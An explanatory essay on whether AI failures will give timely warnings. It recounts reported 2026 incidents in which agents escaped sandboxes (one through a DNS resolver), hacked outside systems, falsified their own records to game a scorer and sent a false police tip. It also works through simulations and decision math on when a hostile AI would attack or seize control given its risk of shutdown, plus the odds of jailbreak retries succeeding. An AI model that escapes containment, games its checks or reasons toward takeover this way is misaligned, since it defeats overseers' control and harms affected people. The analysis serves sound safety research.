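In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, were built with anything like today's methods, humanity would not survive. Their online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, explains why they do not count on a warning in time to prevent this. A superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down, so a disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People may then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with an AI's help, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad users and that they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

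Yudkowsky and Soares also think people get used to warnings. They recall that around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs later did both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They see COVID as a similar case. Scientists could not rule out that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted.

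People who take a warning seriously still need to be able to learn from it. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace bad behaviour to its cause in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

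The more hopeful view is that weak AI systems will try and fail many times before any system is strong enough to succeed, so people will see the problem while it is still small. This assumes that AIs would attack too early, which is uncertain. Accidents also give engineers failures to study, as plane crashes do for aviation investigators, and shocks sometimes move governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock is useful mainly to people who have a plan ready.

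### What happened, and why

After a failed attempt, defenders can fix the flaw the agents used, which makes one route harder. They can stop the model, which may end the campaign. Or they can slow the whole field, which delays more capable agents and gives everyone longer to prepare.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of the US House unveiled an AI "kill switch" bill | Direct |
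| 28 July | AI workers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | Unclear: the letter gives another reason |
| 7 August | OpenAI held back its next model, Astra | OpenAI called it a separate matter |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a slowdown, including a two-week training pause | Direct, though Astra was also a reason |
| By 2 September | Anthropic announced a pause of several weeks | Indirect: followed Anthropic's own incidents |
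| September | Members of Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No direct link: it targets superintelligence |
| 25 September | OpenAI announced a second pause | Followed a new escape on 20 September |
| 9 October | The US government made incident reporting mandatory | Followed Anthropic's incidents |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay to its next model | None: its chief executive said no incident prompted it |

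### Fixing the flaw

OpenAI tried the narrowest response in early July, before the attack, when it closed the flaw in its package store, rebuilt the store and let the agents return. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, argues that OpenAI should have stopped training every affected model and gone back to versions from before the agents' message board existed, since erasing the board could not undo whatever the models had learned from using it.

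The repairs after 20 July were much more extensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services, and monitoring of all training and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools. The monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the training and tests it covers.

A much simpler measure, giving the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with, might also have helped. OpenAI later found that this could make its models' attempts to break into the surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer during ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July attack. Much of the danger therefore came from how OpenAI ran the test, although a measure that works against a known kind of attack may be less effective against a new one.

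On 20 September, an agent escaped its restrictions again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that it was working on a search task and was not supposed to have internet access. But it could reach a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and it used this to send questions to a public chatbot. The August repairs had left this route open. In July, an OpenAI employee had told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that "it's impossible to patch every single thing" that a creative AI can do.

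Detection had improved far more than containment. OpenAI reported that its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company had previously taken almost eight weeks to stop agents after staff first saw them reach the internet in late May. But the new monitors may have missed other attempts. Kahn writes that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

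### Stopping the model

OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the July attack, paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) links the slowdown to the attack, which was one of two reasons OpenAI gave. The other was evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that no single event had been decisive and that several research findings had shown models behaving in ways the company did not intend.

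It is less clear that the incident caused the delay to Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the model's hacking ability as the reason, and Astra had no part in the July attack. Mowshowitz thinks delaying Astra would probably have been right even without the attack, because OpenAI's own safety rules called for it. But a source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The delay was short, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its concerns.

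OpenAI's response to the September escape came much closer to the "one and done" rule. After one agent sent some questions to a chatbot, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent, which it had not done in early July.

This kind of response is expensive, so a company may not keep it up if escapes are frequent. OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October that it was resuming training, four weeks after the pause became public.

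Anthropic's response is the best evidence that a public failure can help other defenders. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs from its own hacking tests, and it found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached real systems. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The Claude models had internet access because of a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a sandbox.

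Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which invented online identities and tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task before alerting a human. Automatic blocking could matter if agents act faster than people can respond, since OpenAI's rules gave staff up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm was false.

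### Slowing the field

More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the request for "an international effort" to develop these tools.

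It is unclear how much the attack influenced the letter. Nolan writes in her September article that the wave of incidents prompted it, but the text, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, starts from the concern that companies may be close to automating AI research. The attack may have persuaded people to sign a letter that made its case on other grounds. Some people in the industry thought the letter led to the training pauses of August and September.

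Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories wanted government help. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so each may keep going even if all would prefer to slow down together. In Hirshleifer's terms, restraint is a weakest-link good, because the field moves as fast as its least restrained company.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the signatories. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". It also covers the release of Astra, which people in the industry were calling a "generational leap". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the companies' temporary pauses were a good first step. He said the field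 still needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is at most indirect evidence that the warnings worked. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two or three days. Even a long pause at one leading company may therefore do little to slow the field.

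### Laws and bills

Before the incident, the US government had chosen a voluntary approach. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes an order that let companies submit advanced models for government testing before release. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. By August, officials had briefed companies on how the reviews might work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the process was still voluntary and the government had not published the details.

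State laws did not oblige OpenAI to disclose the attack either. California and New York required large AI companies to report safety incidents but, Booth explains, only those that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the legislature's original version would have covered the attack, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, considered it a mistake to settle for the narrower law after the governor had vetoed a broader one.

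By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). European law was already broader. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) finds that the Act required companies to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but might not require them to report future ones.

The quickest reaction in Congress was a bill, unveiled two days after OpenAI's disclosure, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Its sponsors had probably been working on it before the news broke, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares' point about having a plan ready.

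Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

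The main binding federal measure came on 9 October. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the administration now required all AI companies to report security incidents and fix their causes. AiSeek is a weak source because its articles are machine-written summaries of other reporting. According to AiSeek, the government acted because an Anthropic model had accessed government systems, but it had not said how it would punish companies that did not comply. The rule could help defenders learn from one another's failures, but it does not stop a model or slow AI development.

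### A false tip to the police

Also on 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. This kept it from doing much harm but did not reveal that an AI had sent it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic does not appear to have designed the model to deceive the police, and the model did not need to hide what it had done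 because nobody was looking for it.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This does more than fix one flaw, because it removes every opportunity that depends on live access during tests. But the company also learns less about how its models behave online before customers use them there.

### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it might be the last warning this clear. In a typical known case of cheating six months earlier, a single agent changed a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra said this felt more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover. Cotra also expected that within about six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden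 group of copies running inside an AI company.

In Cotra's scenario, such a group would recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it. The company would meanwhile hand more of its work to AI, until the group controlled both the company and the development of its next models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models too.

Cotra worries about hiding because the July agents were trying to fool an automated scoring system and made little effort to hide from people. Agents trying to deceive human investigators could have hidden their actions much better. A company might also play down what it found.

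An AI's seizure of power could take much longer than six months, because that timeline covers only the first step, the hidden group of copies. Some readers had asked how an AI could seize power that quickly without robots or new weapons. Others proposed disconnecting the computers from the internet. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often do this, and that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Disconnection would make attacks on outsiders much harder, but it would do less against a hidden group inside the company, especially if the company wants its agents to work on its own systems.

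A more serious objection is that an agent trying only to pass a test has little reason to stay hidden after the test ends. Redwood Research, which took part in the outside investigation, described the July agents as seeking a high score, not pursuing a long-term scheme. Still, some agents falsified their own records in pursuit of that score, and training on many long tasks could reward more patient behaviour.

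The warnings have continued, with the September escape and Anthropic's October report. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading companies. But none of the later cases was as dramatic as the July attack, and a long run of small incidents may make each new one seem less remarkable, as Yudkowsky and Soares feared.

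Large groups struggle to stay hidden because one careless member can expose them all, but agents that run on the same model may all be careful in the same ways. A mistake also exposes the group only if someone recognises its significance, which OpenAI's staff did not do in May.

It may also become harder to tell whether the situation is improving. Suppose agents make 100 unauthorised attempts this year and people notice half of them. If agents make 400 attempts next year and people notice only one in ten, the number of known incidents falls from 50 to 40, while the number of unnoticed attempts rises from 50 to 360. Outsiders could check by searching a sample of the companies' records, but so far they have depended on the companies for access. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that OpenAI chose who investigated the July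 attack and what the investigators saw.

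## A simulation of rival AIs that attack too early

Hope for a warning shot depends on some AI attacking before it is strong enough to win. Coup plotters who expect to be executed if they fail wait for good odds, and a careful AI might do the same and give no warning. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that if there are many hostile AIs, one will attack too early anyway. Each AI has to judge when it is ready, and the one that most overrates itself attacks first, probably fails, and alerts people to the danger from the rest.

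The name comes from a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges at monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. titotal describes the argument as speculation and the simulations as illustrations, not predictions.

### A thousand guesses

In the first simulation, a thousand hostile AIs exist from the start and prepare in secret. Each estimates how many years it must prepare to have a good chance of victory, say 80%, and attacks after that many years. The correct number is 10 years. The estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12.

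Most of these AIs guess fairly well, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years and never came close to 10.

The lowest of many guesses is extreme because each AI is another chance for a large mistake. A single AI has a 0.135% chance of guessing below 4 years, which is three standard deviations too low. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, with misjudgements in place of successes. The chance that at least one AI guesses this low is 1.3% among ten AIs and 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 74%, among a thousand.

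With only ten AIs, the most common date for the first attack moves to about 7.5 years, and the first attack is still almost always early. Each AI has an even chance of guessing 10 years or more, so all ten do so only about one time in a thousand. With three AIs, the first attack is sometimes on time, because all three guess 10 years or more one time in eight.

titotal thinks the argument also applies to people who use AI to seize power, but less strongly, because few people want to rule the world and there may be only one or two such plots. Many more would like to take over a company or a small country. Those goals are also easier, so attempts at them should come earlier and serve as warnings.

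The simulation gives the date of the first attack but not its chance of success. If an AI that attacks far too early still had a 5% chance of winning, fourteen such attacks would have about an even chance of including a success. If nobody reacted to the failures, about 23 of the thousand AIs would attack in the first six years and about 159 in the first eight, each better prepared than the one before. The argument therefore holds only if the first failure, or one of the first few, is a terminal detection for the whole group of AIs, so that the worst-judged attempt decides the outcome for all of them (the weakest-link reading). Otherwise, the group can make many more attempts.

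### AIs that arrive one after another

In reality, developers release AIs over time, and the early ones are weaker, so titotal's second simulation spreads the releases over five years. From the first AI to the last, the preparation time needed falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from 3 years to 1.

Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years in, and the median attacker moved 7.6 years too early. The best AIs appear too late to prevent this, since the last one arrives in year five and needs a year to prepare, so it cannot attack before year six even with perfect judgement.

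The AIs did win in a third version, which covers 50 years. Over that time, the preparation an AI needs falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates falls from 10 years to 0.1. An early AI that guesses 30 years too low still plans to prepare for 70 years, while the last AI is ready 51 years into the simulation. When titotal lowered the initial preparation time to 70 years, the first attack was premature again. The AIs therefore win if capabilities improve quickly and the early AIs' errors are small compared with the time they need. titotal considers this unlikely, and adds that people would at least have decades to discover the plots.

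The second simulation assumes that weaker AIs are worse at judging their own chances. In January 2024, titotal's evidence for overconfidence was mostly ChatGPT's mistakes, but researchers have since measured it directly. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chances on command-line computer tasks before starting. The strongest, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. One of the small models gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it then failed all 32 times. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time.

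The evidence is mixed on whether self-assessment improves steadily as models do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although Anthropic's Claude models were improving. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports that leading models released since early 2024 show a growing ability to assess their own confidence. All of these tests used ordinary questions and tasks. An AI can't rehearse taking over the world without risking exposure, so its errors in judging whether it would succeed are probably larger.

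### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had already described the same statistical effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are larger and goes ahead, so the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for everyone.

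In the model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action as its true value plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one agent mistakes it for a good one follows the same formula as before. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent makes the mistake 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four agents makes it is about 50%.

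titotal's AIs suffer from the same curse as Bostrom and colleagues' agents, who act too often as a group even though they all want the common good. The AIs may want quite different things, but one AI's rash attack still ruins the plans of the others, which in this case benefits people.

The agents can protect themselves by being more cautious when there are more of them. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, two agents do best if each acts only when it estimates the value to be above 0.54, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. Each agent should assume that it is the most optimistic and consider whether the action would still look good. A hostile AI that judged itself ready in year four could likewise notice that none of the other 999 had attacked yet and conclude that it was probably wrong.

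This remedy works if all the agents use it, but a single AI that ignores it can still attack too early. Rivals also give an AI a reason to hurry, because an AI that wants the world for itself loses if another AI takes it first. This differs from Bostrom and colleagues' model, in which it doesn't matter who performs a useful action.

### The cost of waiting

titotal lists several other dangers for an AI that waits. People may discover its plans, shut it down or ban AI altogether. Its developer may also retrain it or replace it with a newer model.

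Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 40% chance in five years. If it runs a 20% risk each year that someone stops or replaces it, it has a 33% chance of lasting five years. Waiting then gives it a 13% chance of winning, so it should wait. If the yearly risk is 25%, waiting gives it only a 9.5% chance, so it should attack now.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) leaves out this trade-off. In its model, an AI earns a reward in every period while it runs, and people may shut it down in any period. The AI can give up a fixed amount of reward to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per period and the AI values each period 1% less than the one before, obeying is worth about 50 periods of reward and seizing control is worth about 99. The AI should therefore seize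 control if doing so takes less than about 49 periods of reward.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The AI then gains nothing by waiting, so it should attack immediately or never, and the model cannot produce a warning shot. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose the model is changed so that the only penalty for attacking is shutdown if the attack fails. With a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the AI prefers an immediate attack to lifelong obedience only if its chance of success is above 51%. If the risk is 10%, a chance of just over 9% is enough. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may therefore accept poor odds, which supports titotal's suggestion that the weakest AIs could be the most desperate.

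But even a doomed AI may have a better option than attacking. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary hostile model in March 2028 that judges its chances realistically. It finds security flaws in its data centre, but none gives it a good enough chance of gaining power to justify the risk of getting caught. It never tries to take over, so nobody learns that it is hostile. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable hostile model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

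The earlier model could also help a successor win, for example by writing insecure software or doing poor safety research. It would gain from this only if the successor shared its goals or rewarded it, which Redwood Research considers doubtful. People could therefore promise it resources in return for revealing its hostility. If the AI believed the promise, this would provide a warning without an attack.

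### Sudden progress and alliances

titotal concedes that the argument fails if an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight, because there may be no time for a weaker AI to attack first. titotal thinks such a jump is very unlikely. Even if one is possible, it may require AIs better than those that exist now, and weaker ones could attack before anyone builds them. *Will there be warning shots?* also expects any clear AI disaster to come from a much weaker system. Its disagreement with titotal is mostly about whether people would respond well.

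The AIs might instead cooperate and restrain the most reckless among them. titotal doubts this because developers train different AIs in very different ways. If even a tenth of them were irrational, the others could not be sure which to trust. An alliance would also be easier for people to detect than a single plotter, and a member might gain a lot by betraying it.

The July attack on Hugging Face weakens this reply. Hundreds of agents worked together and none reported the others, but nearly all of them ran on the same model. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers a wider range of groups, from a swarm of identical AIs to a government of different ones that collects taxes and runs a police force. An AI police force could stop a reckless member before it attacked. But building one in secret would take a lot of organisation, and the reckless AIs might attack in the meantime.

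### AIs that wait for near certainty

A hostile AI might know that it could be wrong and attack only when it felt 99.999% sure of winning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if an AI expected people to shut it down when they discovered its plans, it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. According to *Scheming AIs* (2023), the typical schemer aims at human disempowerment from the beginning, even if that won't be possible for a long time.

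titotal agrees that some AIs might be this cautious, and that they would probably win even if they attacked somewhat early, but sees no reason why all of them would be. Suppose 990 of the thousand AIs wait for near certainty and the other ten behave as in the first simulation. The first attack then comes most often after seven years or so, as it does with ten AIs. The caution of the majority delays the warning by three or four years and means that the first attacker is better prepared.

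Today's models are fairly cautious when failure is penalized. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Every model remained overconfident, but several became much more selective after some failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ended up accepting about half of the contracts, although its stated confidence fell only slightly. An AI that is risk-averse in this way may hold back even if it overestimates its abilities.

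Developers may also catch reckless AIs that attack during testing, and retrain or discard them. If this removes only the AIs that attack too early, most of those released to the public will be patient, and titotal's thousand guesses will no longer include the lowest.

### Errors in common

titotal's AIs make independent mistakes. Real ones may share training data and methods, and copies of one model share almost everything, so if one AI overestimates how long it needs, the others may do so too. A thousand AIs that all make the same error provide only one guess.

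A second version of the first simulation splits each AI's error into two parts, one shared by all thousand AIs and one specific to that AI. The standard deviation of the total error stays at 2 years, and the table shows how the results change as the shared part makes up more of the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

| Share of the variance in common | Average date of the first attack | Chance that it comes at 10 years or later |
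|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 100% | 10 years | 50% |

The argument still holds if the AIs share a moderate amount of error. But if 90% of the variance in their errors is shared, a thousand AIs are about as likely to give no early warning as three AIs with independent errors.

titotal's answer would presumably be that there will be many different AIs, since the post counts successive versions of a model separately. This is plausible for AIs from different companies, but much less so for thousands of agents that run on one model.

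Shared errors can also help people. If all the AIs are overconfident, as the models in the tests were, the first attack comes even earlier than in titotal's simulation. The danger is greatest when the AIs share an accurate or overly cautious view of their chances.

### Attacks too weak to frighten anyone

The AI that judges its own strength worst is probably also bad at attacking. titotal admits that the first attempt might be laughable and convince people that AI poses no threat, which could leave the remaining AIs in less danger than before. titotal expects this to be a problem only if there are few hostile AIs. If there are many, slightly stronger attacks would follow, one after another, until people understood what was happening.

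The responses to the 2026 incidents only partly support this reply, since companies tightened their security and paused some training but soon resumed it. The reply also assumes that people recognise the early attempts as attacks. In titotal's own imagined history, people first mistake AIs that escape onto the internet for badly written malware. The world takes notice only when an AI kills several people to hide a secret laboratory. Several dozen other AIs then attack at once and all fail, but they attack only because the first one's exposure has led them to expect a crackdown, which makes waiting more dangerous.

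## Many copies of one model

An AI company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If they all tried to break into the same system, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would treat each copy as an independent attempt. But copies share their weights, so they tend to know and overlook the same things, and a thousand copies may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

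### A success rate for each kind of task

Suppose that each kind of task has its own success rate p, and that p is the same for every copy. On a task with rate p, all n copies fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who doesn't know how hard the task will be has to average this over all the tasks it might be, which statisticians write as E[(1 − p)ⁿ]. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

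This is called a *mixture model* because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. If p is 1% on every task, at least one of 100 copies succeeds 63% of the time, as before. At the other extreme, all the copies succeed on the same one task in a hundred and fail on the rest. The average p is still 1%, but 100 copies then have only a 1% chance of success, the same as a single copy.

In an intermediate case, p varies across tasks and follows a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(0.01, 0.99) has an average of 1%, but p is below one in a million on about 87% of tasks and above one half on about 0.7%. A hundred copies then have about a 5% chance of at least one success.

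The chance is so low because every failure is evidence that the task is one of the hopeless ones. The first try has a 1% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 0.5% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 0.33% chance. Try j has a chance of 0.01/j if all the earlier ones failed, so the hundredth has a 0.01% chance. The chance that all hundred fail is (1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × … × (1 − 0.01/100), or about 95%.

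| Number of copies | p is 1% on every task | p follows Beta(0.01, 0.99) | All copies succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 13% | 1% |

With this Beta distribution, a thousand copies do about as well as seven or eight independent attempts at 1% each, and a million do about as well as fourteen. Variation matters much less when it is milder. Beta(1, 99) also has an average of 1%, but p is rarely more than a few percentage points away from it, and at least one of a hundred copies succeeds 50% of the time.

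The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. Suppose each copy has, on average, a 1% chance of a slip that exposes the whole group. Among a hundred copies, the chance of at least one slip is 63% if they slip independently, but it falls to 5% or 1% if their slips are correlated as in the table. Similarity between copies therefore hurts an attacker that needs only one copy to succeed (the strongest-link reading) and helps an attacker that needs every copy to avoid mistakes (the weakest-link reading).

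### How much repeated tries have helped

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave language models up to 10,000 separate tries at each problem in mathematics and programming, and counted the problems solved at least once. The models are long out of date, but the gains from repeated tries were large. The last two columns of the table compare those gains with the gains the simple formula would predict if every problem were equally hard.

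| Model and type of problem | Solved with one try | Solved with many tries | Prediction if all problems were equally hard | Independent tries that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) | Practically 100% | About 5 |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) | 86% | About 370 |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) | Practically 100% | About 310 |

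So retries turned a model that almost never succeeded into one that sometimes did, but most of the retries were redundant. Some models gained nothing, including the eight Pythia models, which solved no competitive programming problems even with 10,000 tries at each.

Running a weaker model several times could also be cheaper than running a stronger one once. Five tries with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the software problems for $10.80 in total, while one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, solved 26.7% for $51.

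All of this assumes that something can pick out the successful try. Automatic tests did this for programs, but for mathematics problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues had to rely on majority votes or a second model's scores. When they went from 100 tries to 10,000 with one Llama model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. An agent trying to break into a server usually has an automatic check, since a password either works or doesn't, but it has no such check for choosing among a thousand plans for winning over an army.

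*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the gains come so slowly. On any one problem, each extra try cuts the chance that every try fails by the same factor, so that chance soon becomes tiny. The average over many problems falls much more slowly, because a few extremely hard problems stay unsolved long after the others. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, this average eventually falls in proportion to n^(−α). In the earlier example α is 0.01, so using ten times as many copies reduces the average by only about 2%.

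The same pattern appeared in *jailbreaks*, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The data covered 159 harmful requests and models from several companies. The exception was a small Llama model, which attackers could get to comply with every request within their budget of tries. No request had a success rate close to zero on that model, so nothing slowed the attackers down. For a defender facing many retries, the number of targets with a success rate close to zero therefore matters more than the average rate.

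Newer measurements suggest that retries can also close the gap between a weaker and a stronger version of a model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. With one try per task, the extra training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. With five tries, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost vanished. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. A safety test that allows one try could therefore greatly understate how dangerous a model would be with twenty.

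In other cases retries add almost nothing. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, gave some agents three tries at each task. On one class of tasks, GPT-6-astra's three tries at each task either all succeeded or all failed. Three tries are too few to rule out a rare success, but this result fits the last column of the first table better than it fits the simple formula.

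### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies may not give an attacker fully independent attempts, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, mixing models will become less useful as they improve.

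The agreement can be much stronger. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

That last number is weak evidence that an attacker needing only one success would do well. On questions with four options, fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. An attacker trying to break into a well-defended system has far more than four options, and nearly all of them are wrong.

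Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking 15 models for rough numerical estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. For any given question, the answers varied independently, as the mixture model assumes, but around the same wrong number. Making the models' answers more random changed the error by about 1% at most. Letting the copies debate reduced their disagreement by 93% without correcting the error they shared.

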